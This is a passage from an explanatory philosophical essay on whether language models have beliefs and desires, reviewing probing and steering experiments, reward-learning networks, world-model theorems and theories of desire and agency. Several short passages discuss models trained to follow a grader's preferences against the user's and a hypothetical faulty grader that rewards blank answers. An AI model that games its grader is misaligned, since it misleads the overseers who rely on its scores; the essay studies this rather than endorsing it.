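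Consistency seems to improve with ability. In Wang and colleagues' study, more capable models were less likely to choose in circles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), and their preferences were stronger. This makes it harder to dismiss their choices as noise. But a better predictor would also portray a character with fixed tastes more consistently, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the tastes belong to the model.

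## Can a model's internal states settle what its behaviour leaves open?

Behaviour often fits more than one combination of belief and desire, as with Ann and Ben's identical bets. Researchers can read and change any number in a language model as it runs, which gives them evidence that nobody has for a person. If one state in a model works as a belief and another as a desire, changing one should have different effects from changing the other.

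Altering a belief-like state should change both a system's predictions and its choices, while altering a desire-like state should change only its choices. A thermostat shows the same pattern in a simple form. Suppose it registers a room temperature of 60 degrees, is set to 70 and is running the heater. Warming the sensor until it registers 75 changes the display and switches the heater off. Lowering the setting to 50 also switches the heater off, but the display still shows 60.

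The coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a correct guess pays 1 for "heads" and 5 for "tails". A system that estimates the chance correctly and wants money says "tails". An experimenter then either raises its estimate of the chance of heads to 90% or makes it want to be right regardless of the payment.

| Alteration | Forecast of heads | Value to the system of saying "heads" / "tails" | Choice |
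|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 / 1.5 | tails |
| The estimate rises to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.5 | heads |
| The system wants only to be right | 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.3 | heads |

Both alterations change the choice to "heads", and only the forecast differs between them. An alteration that merely made the word "heads" more likely could also produce the bottom row. To rule that out, the experimenter can switch to a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and pay 5 for a correct "heads". A system that wants to be right should now say "tails", while one biased towards the word "heads" should still say it.

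The system must also have nothing to gain by distorting its forecast. Ben places extra value on money after heads. If an experimenter reduced that extra value, both Ben's bets and the probability he states under the Brier score would change, so the experimenter could mistake the value for a belief.

### Reading a state and changing it

A language model processes text in stages called layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate program trained to predict something about the text from the activations alone. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives an example in which researchers give a probe the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" with the label "true", and those for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" with the label "false". After training the probe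 on many such examples, they test it on new sentences. If it labels them correctly, the activations carry information about which sentences are true.

A model's internal states may carry information that the model doesn't use. A car's bonnet gets warm when the engine runs, so its temperature carries information about the engine, but the car doesn't use that information. Chalmers explains that many philosophical theories of representation appeal to both information and use: a state represents something partly because it correlates with that thing and partly because it drives suitable behaviour. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations directly, which they call steering, and seeing what the model does next.

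Chalmers describes an experiment that combined the two methods. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board. A probe could identify from the network's activations which squares held black tiles and which held white ones. When the researchers altered the activations so that a black tile registered as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

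Chalmers also discusses an experiment on GPT-J, an early language model. Meng and colleagues found a middle layer that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and researchers can retrain that layer until the model answers "Rome". The altered model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change affects practical advice as well as a statement of fact, as a change of belief should. But the altered model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would make both completions, so the alteration seems to affect something narrower than a belief.

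### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

Accuracy means that the state is usually right about things the model should know. Coherence means that the state is roughly consistent, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true, and it marks a reworded sentence the same way as the original. Coherence should also extend to combined sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use means that the model relies on the state to produce its output, as people rely on beliefs.

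A state can meet the accuracy criterion on plain statements but clearly fail the coherence criterion when statements are negated. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that told true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy, but their sentences included "Penguins can fly" and nothing like "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

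Later work by Bürger and colleagues, which Friedman and Duede summarise, suggests how this can happen. It found two patterns in models' activations that relate to truth. One is the same for plain and negated sentences, and the other reverses in negated ones. Suppose each pattern has a value of 1 or −1, and a probe trained on plain sentences has learned to add them.

| Sentence | Pattern that ignores negation | Pattern that reverses with negation | Sum |
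|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penguins can fly | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penguins cannot fly | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The sum perfectly separates true plain sentences from false ones, but it doesn't help separate true negated sentences from false ones. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence could learn to use only the first pattern.

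Accuracy and coherence together aren't enough to identify a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the properties "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to verify online" match the truth on nearly any set of sentences researchers can test with. Including common misconceptions would help separate truth from popular opinion, but separating truth from expert opinion is much harder, since researchers need experts to tell them which sentences are true.

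Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with someone who is leaving the house in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose an experimenter alters the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" until it registers as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper because it offers at least some protection. A change of belief should have this effect, since the aim of staying dry still guides the advice. If the experimenter had removed that aim instead, the model might have recommended the apple and still said that umbrellas keep people dry.

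Testing how a model actually uses a belief is harder, because the belief's effect depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceitful one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things. An experimenter therefore has to know something about a model's desires before checking how it uses its beliefs. Ramsey faced the same problem when he used bets to measure belief.

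### A matching list for desires

Desires can't be judged by accuracy, because an unfulfilled desire is not a mistake. A desire-like state should persist when the evidence shows that the desired outcome hasn't happened, and weaken when that outcome loses its value, as pellets did for the rats they had made ill. It should also produce a consistent ranking of options, whatever their wording or order. If it is a desire for a grader's approval, the same state should affect both the code and the essays the model writes.

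To count as a desire, an internal state has to work together with the system's beliefs. Friedman and Duede draw one such condition from work by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, which is that a system with a desire tends to act in ways that would fulfil the desire if its beliefs were true. This suggests an experiment that alters a belief and a supposed desire together. Suppose a model seems to want a grader's approval and believes that the grader likes short answers. Making it believe that the grader likes long answers should make its answers longer. If the experimenter first switches off the supposed desire, the same change in belief should make much less difference.

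Philosophers also have longer lists of the features of desire. Friedman and Duede report one from Cappelen and Dever, who follow Schroeder. It has eight features, and a system must have enough of them to count as desiring something. For example, someone who desires an outcome tends to notice information about it, believe that it is good, and feel pleasure when it seems to be coming about. Researchers could measure whether a model gives extra weight to relevant information, but they have no agreed way to test a model for pleasure.

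### Networks that learn to estimate reward

Training for reward might produce belief-like states even if nobody trains for them directly. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small recurrent networks, which carry some of their activity from one moment to the next. The networks were trained only to estimate how much reward was coming.

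The tasks came from experiments on mice. An odour signals a drink that arrives between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later, and in one version 10% of the drinks never come. In that version, an ideal observer starts with a 90% probability that a drink is coming and lowers it as time passes without one. When half of the drinks that do come would have arrived, the probability is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.1), or 82%. When nine-tenths would have arrived, it is 47%, and after 2.8 seconds it is zero. Hennig's group used "belief" to mean an ideal observer's probabilities over 25 hidden states of the task, and these states also recorded the time elapsed.

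The researchers trained 12 networks on each version, then used a simple formula to reconstruct the ideal observer's beliefs from the networks' activity. The formula accounted for 67% of the variation in those beliefs when some drinks failed to arrive and 61% when they always arrived. The networks' output was a single number, the expected reward, so the researchers did not explicitly train them to track all 25 states.

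The same formula accounted for 41% and 38% of the variation in networks that had received no training at all. A large enough random network responds to its inputs in so many ways that a researcher can usually find some combination of responses that resembles a belief. A probe can therefore succeed largely because of its own training. Hennig and colleagues found a better sign of learning in how long a network kept responding to each event. The task requires a longer memory after an odour than after a drink, because the drink may take up to 2.8 seconds to follow the odour, while the next odour can follow the drink after about two. Every trained network showed this difference, but the untrained ones did not reliably show it.

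A network can estimate reward without representing the full set of beliefs. Networks with only two units estimated it accurately, but the ideal beliefs were much harder to reconstruct from their activity. Hennig and colleagues examined what the networks' activity resembled, but didn't alter it to see whether the reward estimates changed. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the activity contained information about the beliefs than that the networks used that information.

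These networks do not provide evidence of desire either. As with Pavlov's dogs, nothing they did affected whether the drink came. An estimate of future reward is itself a prediction, which training corrects according to whether the reward arrives. Researchers who find a representation of expected reward inside a language model may therefore have found another belief-like state. To provide evidence of desire, they would also have to show that the model chooses actions because of that representation.

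### A model of the world recovered from actions

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that a system good enough at achieving many different goals must contain information about how its environment works. The system picks each action based on its goal and everything that has happened so far. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the system can observe these fully, and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the system has at least two actions to choose from, and that the probability of each result depends only on the current state and the action and doesn't change over time.

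The main condition concerns competence. Goals can involve a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching the kitchen, then turning on the dishwasher. For every such goal, the system's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible system, where δ is its failure rate. If *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, an observer can recover an estimate of *P* from the system's choices with an error of at most

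√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by having the system choose between pairs of goals and finding the point where its choice switches. Suppose a lever flips a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The system must pull the lever ten times, and can aim for either "at most *r* heads" or "more than *r* heads". If *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better goal, with a 65% chance of success. If *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. If a perfect system switches at 7, the coin's chance of heads must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, it would switch at 70, which narrows the range to about 0.69 to 0.70.

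A mediocre system makes the switching point less exact, but longer goals can make up for that. For a probability of 0.7, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.065 if the system is perfect at goals of up to 101 steps. If the system succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible system, but at goals of up to 10,001 steps, the maximum error is about 0.02. The error can be much larger relative to the probability when an event is rare. For a result with a probability of 0.001, the error for a perfect system with 101-step goals could be up to 0.0045, over four times the probability.

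The result doesn't apply to a system that pursues only immediate outcomes. If one button turns on a lamp 90% of the time and another 60%, such a system only has to know which button is better. Richens and colleagues proved that its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained systems failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence condition, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to systems that can't observe everything or that choose partly at random, and shows that less general systems also contain enough information to recover a model.

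Unlike Savage's theorem, this one doesn't assume that the system's preferences are rational. It also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the observer already knows the goal and assumes that the system is fairly good at achieving it. But it can't show what the system wants, because the goal is an input, like the payoffs that Smolin and Wilder wrote into their prompts.

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that the system's policy contains the information, not that the system plans with it. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, but it would contain no separate estimate of the coin for an experimenter to alter. The theorem gives researchers good reason to expect belief-like information in a capable system, but they still have to intervene on the system to find a state it uses as a belief.

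### The search for goals inside language models

Researchers have looked inside language models for beliefs much more often than for desires. Friedman and Duede wrote in May 2026 that there were "few" attempts to identify desires this way. The closest results they discuss are about intentions and come from Williams's work on two kinds of internal state.

Researchers can build a "function vector" from prompts that contain a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. They average the outputs of the parts of the model that matter most for the task. Adding the resulting list of numbers to the model's activations can make it carry out the task. Researchers have also found that when Anthropic's model Claude writes a rhyming couplet, some of its internal activity represents a possible final word for a line well before the model writes it, and influences the words leading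 up to it.

According to Friedman and Duede, Williams concludes that these internal states guide what the model does and can concern something several words ahead, but lack the commitment of a human intention. A model that seems to have settled on "hat" as its final word may still be influenced by "cat". Friedman and Duede reply that people also choose plans that leave a fallback open, so the influence of "cat" doesn't rule out an intention to write "hat".

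A planned rhyme is also a poor way to distinguish belief from desire. The same output serves as the model's prediction of the next word and its choice of what to write, so altering the plan changes both. An experimenter would need a separate prediction, such as which word another poet would choose in the same place.

None of the experiments described by Chalmers, by Herrmann and Levinstein, or by Friedman and Duede has shown the double pattern in a network trained on reward. The Othello and Eiffel Tower experiments come fairly close to showing the belief half. To show the desire half, someone would have to alter a candidate desire and show that the model's choices change in the right way across many situations while its predictions stay the same.

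The o3 checkpoints in which Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs about the grader would be well suited to testing this. An experimenter could look for an internal state that makes the model follow the grader's preferences, then suppress that state. If the model stopped writing code in the grader's favourite style but could still identify which style the grader rewards and predict each answer's score, the state would behave like a desire for the grader's approval. If the model's answers about the grader also changed, the experimenter would probably have disturbed a belief.

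Even then, the model might be predicting a character who wants approval. Researchers could test this by suppressing the state while the model writes about other people who seek approval from a teacher or an employer. If those characters' behaviour changed too, the state might be part of the model's general understanding of such people. That wouldn't prove the model lacks the desire, because people may also use their own desires to understand those of others.

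### Do internal tests need behaviour first?

Friedman and Duede think that probes and similar methods are too fragile to identify beliefs or desires unless researchers also study behaviour across many contexts. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. An engineer may believe that an old rope will hold her weight but plan a climb on the assumption that it won't. If the rope only had to hold a bag of clothes, she would drop the assumption. Her belief responds to evidence about the rope, while what she accepts also depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on true and false sentences could detect either state.

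The choice of labels can determine what a probe finds. Researchers probing a model trained on Othello games got very different results when they labelled tiles "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". People who look for truth or desire inside a model may likewise impose their own categories on it.

Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience to show how behaviour can guide the search for internal mechanisms. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Scientists studied them by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede recommend varying a language model's instructions, conversation, available tools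 and training before drawing conclusions about its mental states.

Their argument is convincing against relying on probes alone, but it is less of a problem for experiments that vary behaviour and measure internal states together. For example, an experimenter could measure a candidate belief state under each of Smolin and Wilder's different instructions about kidney disease. If the state stayed constant when the stakes changed but changed in response to a new test result, it would look like a belief rather than an acceptance.

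Chalmers wrote before Friedman and Duede, but his case for what he calls propositional interpretability offers an answer to them. Propositional interpretability means explaining an AI system by its attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that a move will win or wanting to win. Chalmers would not rely only on probes to work out these attitudes. He would use evidence that includes the system's inputs and outputs, its history and its environment, as well as its weights and activations. His project therefore already includes the evidence from behaviour that Friedman and Duede ask for. Studying behaviour alone, as Davidson did, would leave out facts that might decide between interpretations, such as where Ben stores his estimate of the coin.

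The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers would also like the log to record the reasons for each attitude. His loose sense of "goal" includes a thermostat's setting, so a log could be useful even if people disagreed about whether the system had a mind.

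Present methods fall far short of producing a full log of a model's beliefs and desires. Most probes need separate training for each proposition, so researchers can find only what they thought to look for. Feng and colleagues made some progress by using probes to identify names and countries separately, then working out which belong together. This lets them recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy" without training a probe on it. Their method still covers only a few kinds of statement, and Chalmers notes that work in this area rarely deals with attitudes other than belief. A log made with these methods would miss a goal that nobody had anticipated, even though the model's developers might need to know about that goal most.

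## Would a model that passes these tests have beliefs and desires?

If a chatbot passed every test described so far, both of its behaviour and of its internal states, philosophers would still disagree about whether it believes or wants anything, because they disagree about what beliefs and desires are.

### Theories based on behaviour

For an interpretationist, a system that passes the tests meets most of the requirements for having beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition from Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Under this definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough, whatever happens inside it. If a single degree of belief predicts a model's stated probabilities, its medical advice and its bets, an interpretationist has good reason to say that the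 model believes something about the patient. Smolin and Wilder don't commit to interpretationism, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

The definition rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's irrational system that wants to lose money but keeps winning it. It also counts against the hypothesis that a system's only desire is to do exactly what it does, because that hypothesis predicts nothing an observer hasn't already seen. Ann and Ben are a harder case, because two hypotheses predict their bets equally well. Taken literally, the definition implies that each of them believes both that heads is 70% likely and that it is 50% likely. An interpretationist can avoid this by including what they would do in other circumstances, since a long run of fair tosses would make them bet differently.

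Dispositionalists hold that beliefs and desires consist of tendencies, above all tendencies to act. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of this view. To desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. On this account, the woman with the umbrella wants to stay dry because she tends to do what would keep her dry if she were right about the weather. Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so an observer has to work out both together, as Ramsey did with bets.

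In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have tendencies of this kind. They argue that a model could have beliefs and desires even though it can only write text, since a person who could act only by writing could still have them, and text allows for complex plans. They cite an experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT offered more after playing the responder. A later version didn't change its offers, but it demanded less as a responder after playing the proposer.

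Coding agents are better evidence. These are language models with access to files and other tools, and they can break a large task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the bug is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The agent's goal comes from a user's instructions, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and several sources shape the agent's behaviour with no clear order of priority. The first seems to me the least serious objection to attributing desires in general, since a builder also gets his instructions from a customer and may still want to finish the kitchen.

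But the builder has his own reasons for taking the job and would stop if the customer stopped paying. Højmark and colleagues looked for something similar in models by testing them in cases where the user's preferences conflicted with the grader's.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that the most serious threat may be models' sensitivity to wording, which makes it hard to see a model as pursuing any one goal. They suggest two replies but leave the question open. Each session may create a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Or the model may always have the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to achieve it. Almost any change of answer could then reflect a new guess about what would please the user, so this second reply needs a test in which the user's wishes stay the same and only the wording changes.

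They also discuss an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a genuine belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence. They answer that even a model with fixed weights can learn from the text in its context. Its activations during a conversation could then amount to beliefs, even if its weights store only unchanging representations.

### Theories that require more

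Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider theories on which behaviour is not enough.

| Theory | What it requires | What passing the tests would show |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | Internal states that have meaning and cause behaviour roughly as everyday psychology describes | Strong evidence of belief and desire, if the internal tests are included |
| Wide dispositionalism | Tendencies to act, to think and to have conscious experiences | At least a borderline case of belief |
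| Hedonic theory of desire | A tendency to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be so | Nothing about desire, unless the model can feel pleasure |
| Psychofunctionalism | States with the roles that science finds in human minds | Little, until researchers know how closely the model works like a human |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that beliefs and desires require consciousness. They argue that if aliens arrived on Earth, people could know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. A person might also act out of duty without getting pleasure from it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that people's habit of attributing beliefs and desires to language models gives some reason to think that models have them, provided that these states don't require much, but it recommends more caution about consciousness. The habit is weak evidence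 by itself, because people also say that a car doesn't want to start.

### The reward theory of desire

In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan explains and defends the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to learning. Schroeder thinks that to desire something is to treat it as a reward. When a person treats something as a reward, representing it as happening tends to help produce a learning signal, which changes how the person is disposed to act, feel or perceive in future. In humans and many other animals, this signal is the release of dopamine in the brain. A desire also usually moves a person to act and gives pleasure when it is satisfied, but Schroeder thinks that neither effect makes it a desire.

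Tan supports the theory with cases in which reward and pleasure do not occur together. In one study, heroin users in hospital could earn a dose of morphine by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did not do this for salt water, but they did it for morphine doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which people in a separate study had rated as worthless. Reward can also occur without action. Galen Strawson imagined "Weather Watchers", creatures that cannot move but feel hope on sunny days and despair on cloudy ones.

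The theory requires that a system's own representation of an outcome play a part in how reward changes the system, so a reward number in a training program isn't enough. Suppose an experimenter's program compares a system's guess with the coin and adjusts the system after a correct guess. The system need not represent that its guess was right, and even if it does, that representation plays no part in the adjustment, so the system doesn't desire to be right. The same is true of ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning. A chatbot may represent its code as passing the checker's tests, but its weights would change in the same way without that representation.

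When a learned reward model grades a chatbot's answers, the reward model's representation of an answer as helpful may well drive the chatbot's learning. But it would be strange to say that the chatbot wants whatever a separate program represents. Tan concludes that actor-critic systems can plausibly have desires. In these systems, one part picks actions while another estimates how well things are going and produces the signal that trains both. A language model would come closest to this if the part that produced its learning signal relied on the model's own representations.

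The reward theory and the animal tests can therefore give different results. A chatbot with fixed weights might stop working for a reward that had lost its value, yet still lack desires under the theory because nothing it represents produces a learning signal. A defender of the theory could look for such a signal within a conversation, for example when a coding agent notices a failed test and tries another method. A pigeon fails the omission test if it keeps pecking a lit key when pecking loses it the grain. Under the theory it may still desire the grain, because grain still produces a learning signal in its brain.

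De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates the learning signal from what an agent aims at. If a mouse gets unexpected cheese after hearing a sound, the cheese produces a reward signal and the mouse comes to value the sound. De Font-Reaulx argues that such signals are evidence of what he calls basic value, much as the image on the retina is evidence of distance. If people wanted the signal itself, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. Someone who treats the signal as evidence has no reason to press the button, because the signal would be misleading, like an optical illusion with a known cause.

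The distinction suggests another test for a language model. Suppose the model learns that a faulty grader gives full marks to blank answers. A model that wants the marks should submit a blank answer, while one that treats marks as evidence of a good answer should ignore those marks. De Font-Reaulx's theory concerns natural agents, and he acknowledges that standard reinforcement learning uses one number both to teach a system and to define its target.

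### Does training for reward create an agent?

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that whether a system has goals depends on how it learned. He holds that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but not those trained by supervised learning, which gives a system the correct output for each input.

Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action. A bird that learns to eat red pellets has an internal state that correlates with red pellets, and it learns to peck when in that state partly because of this correlation. According to Dretske, its pecking is then an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program from 2012 that labels images, meets the same conditions. It has learned to output "panda" in response to an internal pattern of activity that correlates with pandas. But AlexNet isn't pursuing a goal, although it has a function, as a heart does.

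What AlexNet lacks, in Butlin's view, is sensitivity to instrumental value. An agent's learning has to take account of how its outputs affect its later inputs, and has to improve its results over a whole series of steps. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 2 if it turns left, which ends the trial. Turning right earns nothing but leads to a room where it can press a button for a reward of 5. A common method called Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action, and corrects it by some fraction of

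reward now + γ × (best estimate for the next step) − (current estimate),

where γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0 and the method makes each correction in full. Pressing the button raises its estimate to 5. The next time the robot turns right, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Turning right now has a higher estimate than turning left, although it has never earned an immediate reward. The robot turns right because of where that leads.

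The coin-guessing system that is rewarded for correct guesses would generally not be an agent on this account, however well it responded to changes in the rewards. Its guesses don't affect the next toss, so it can't learn to make one guess for the sake of a later opportunity. Butlin says the same of systems that choose repeatedly between slot machines whose payouts never change.

Base models also don't qualify. Their predictions during training had no effect on what came next, so they could not learn to pick a word because of what it would make possible. This holds even though each token they pick when writing a long text becomes part of their next input, which may look like the robot's situation.

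Next-token training teaches a chatbot to use each kind of opening about as often as people had used it, but reinforcement fine-tuning makes openings that lead to more reward more likely. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of a set of sums right when it begins by writing out the calculation, but only 40% when it begins with the answer, and only a correct final answer earns a reward. Reinforcement fine-tuning will make the chatbot more likely to begin with the calculation, even though its opening words earn nothing by themselves.

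According to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin accepted in 2024 that chatbots fine-tuned on human feedback are sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens. But he added that this training treats each prompt separately. It therefore doesn't teach a chatbot to ask a question now because the answer will help it several replies later. Training a coding agent on the final result of a long task would remove much of that limitation.

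### When history matters more than behaviour

Under Butlin's theory, two systems that behave identically can differ in whether they are agents. A reward-trained system remains an agent after its developers stop updating its weights, because its past learning still explains its outputs. A second system trained by supervised learning to copy it exactly is not an agent. Developers train some language models on text written by other models, so two chatbots could pass the same tests even if only one has goals in Butlin's sense. Butlin accepts this kind of consequence, and also thinks that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first.

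STaR, which trains a model to predict its own successful answers, falls between Butlin's two categories. Each update looks like supervised learning, but STaR selects the training text by whether the model's earlier tokens led to a successful answer. Butlin's definition seems to include such a model, because the whole process favours outputs that contribute to later success.

A system also doesn't need to pass the devaluation test to have goals in this sense. Butlin says his account isn't meant to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it won't eat could still be an agent, since it learned to press because of what pressing led to. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) describes a more demanding kind of agency. He argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for something like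 reasons. This is closer to what Heyes and Dickinson wanted to detect, because a system that looks ahead can change its action as soon as it learns that the result has changed.

### The man who turns on radios

An agent may have goals without desiring anything. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined having a disposition to turn on any radio he saw that was off. He saw nothing good in having the radios on, and the disposition was unconnected to his other concerns. He could still choose sensible means, such as plugging a radio in first. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports that Butlin uses this example to argue that a desire must do more than combine with beliefs to produce suitable actions.

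Devaluation might reveal what is odd about this man. Someone who turns on a radio to hear music will stop if every station broadcasts only static. Quinn's man would keep turning radios on, because he never saw any value in the sound. An experimenter who tested only whether he chose effective means would miss this difference.

Butlin proposes two further conditions for desire. The system must use its goals in practical reasoning, so that its choice of action succeeds or fails according to whether it serves those goals. Whether a language model meets this condition depends on whether training has given it the function of reasoning towards goals, or only of predicting how someone who reasons would continue a text. The system must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. In people, frustration can lead someone to give up an unrealistic desire, and reflection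 can lead them to endorse one desire and resist another.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the opposite conclusion for language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores its memories and repeatedly prompts it for the next action. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. Each resident has a written description that includes goals, and one resident's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. It met every other resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like, then used their suggestions. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without citing that goal. The goal is also stored as an English sentence in the agent's files and affects its plans, so it is the kind of internal state that representationalists look for.

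Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer cases like Quinn's with Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that a language agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons its way to that action from its basic goals, and not when it acts from compulsion or rote habit. The Smallville agent invites people because this helps with the party, so its invitations meet this condition.

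Butlin could reply that this explains the agent's interest in the invitations but not its interest in the party. The designers wrote the party goal, and the agents reflect on their memories without revising their goals, so they fail his condition about how desires form. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that people don't become hungry by reasoning either. They could also ask whether Butlin's conditions are necessary for desire or only typical of human desires.

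Quinn's example seems to support Butlin's condition about practical reasoning better than his condition about history. If the man came to love music tomorrow and turned on radios to hear it, he would want them on, even though his disposition to turn them on had a strange origin. A model fine-tuned on reward may meet the condition about history better than the Smallville agents do, because a shared reward signal can shape many of its tendencies together. Even then, the model might not see anything worthwhile in what it pursues.

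### Playing a part

On a sceptical view associated with the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, a chatbot plays a role. When it says that it wants to help, the desire belongs to the character of a helpful assistant, as the ambition in a performance of *Macbeth* belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor. In support of this view, a differently worded prompt can produce a character with quite different aims. A commenter on the newsletter pauldfr replies that people often talk of role play because they mistakenly look for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. The commenter would instead attribute beliefs and desires to separate agents, roughly one for each conversation.

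The comparison with an actor also raises the question of who is acting. An actor has his own beliefs about the play and his own reasons for performing. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that something lacks mental states of its own if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. On this view, a marionette has no mental states of its own because the puppeteer's intentions explain its movements, and a character in a novel has none because the author's intentions explain what the character does.

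Whether a chatbot's character fails in the same way depends on whether the model has beliefs and desires. If the model has beliefs about what the character would say and a desire to write it, then the model is like an author and the character has no mental states. But if the model has no beliefs or desires, there is no author whose mind could explain the character's behaviour, so the condition doesn't rule out the character having mental states. A sceptic who denies that either the model or the character has beliefs and desires therefore needs another argument.

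Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a way to discuss a model's behaviour without settling whether it has beliefs and desires. A system has a "quasi-belief" if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and "quasi-desire" is defined in the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers doesn't claim that quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. If a coding agent quasi-believes that the bug is in a certain file and quasi-desires to fix it, one can expect it to open that file. Chalmers acknowledges that models are inconsistent in some areas, but thinks they are consistent enough in others to have many quasi-beliefs.

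Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs, a question Chalmers has put off. The notion of quasi-belief is mostly enough for an engineer who wants to predict whether a model will deceive its users, but someone who wants to know whether frustrating a model's desires can harm it needs an answer to Congdon's question.

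### Who would have the belief?

A chatbot may be having thousands of conversations at once, and may think a patient is probably ill in one and healthy in another. If the beliefs belonged to the model's weights, the same weights would hold both beliefs. Congdon lists the other possible believers that Chalmers considers. One is the hardware running the model, but a company may spread a conversation over several machines or run many conversations on one machine. Others are a virtual instance of the model and a thread, which follows a conversation from one piece of hardware to the next. Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory.

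The beliefs and desires might instead belong to a character, or persona. The same assistant character might appear in many conversations, and one conversation might contain several characters. Smolin and Wilder cite Beckmann and Butlin's *Where Is the Mind?* (2026) among works that discuss such possibilities, one of which is the model while it has a particular persona.

Smolin and Wilder tested part of this question experimentally. They gave two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, a case such as a game of Werewolf and asked for reasoning about how likely a player was to be the werewolf, but not yet for a number. After collecting several pieces of reasoning about the same case, they returned to each one repeatedly and asked the model to continue from it by stating a probability. They used 30 cases in each of three domains and collected 750 responses from each model in each domain.

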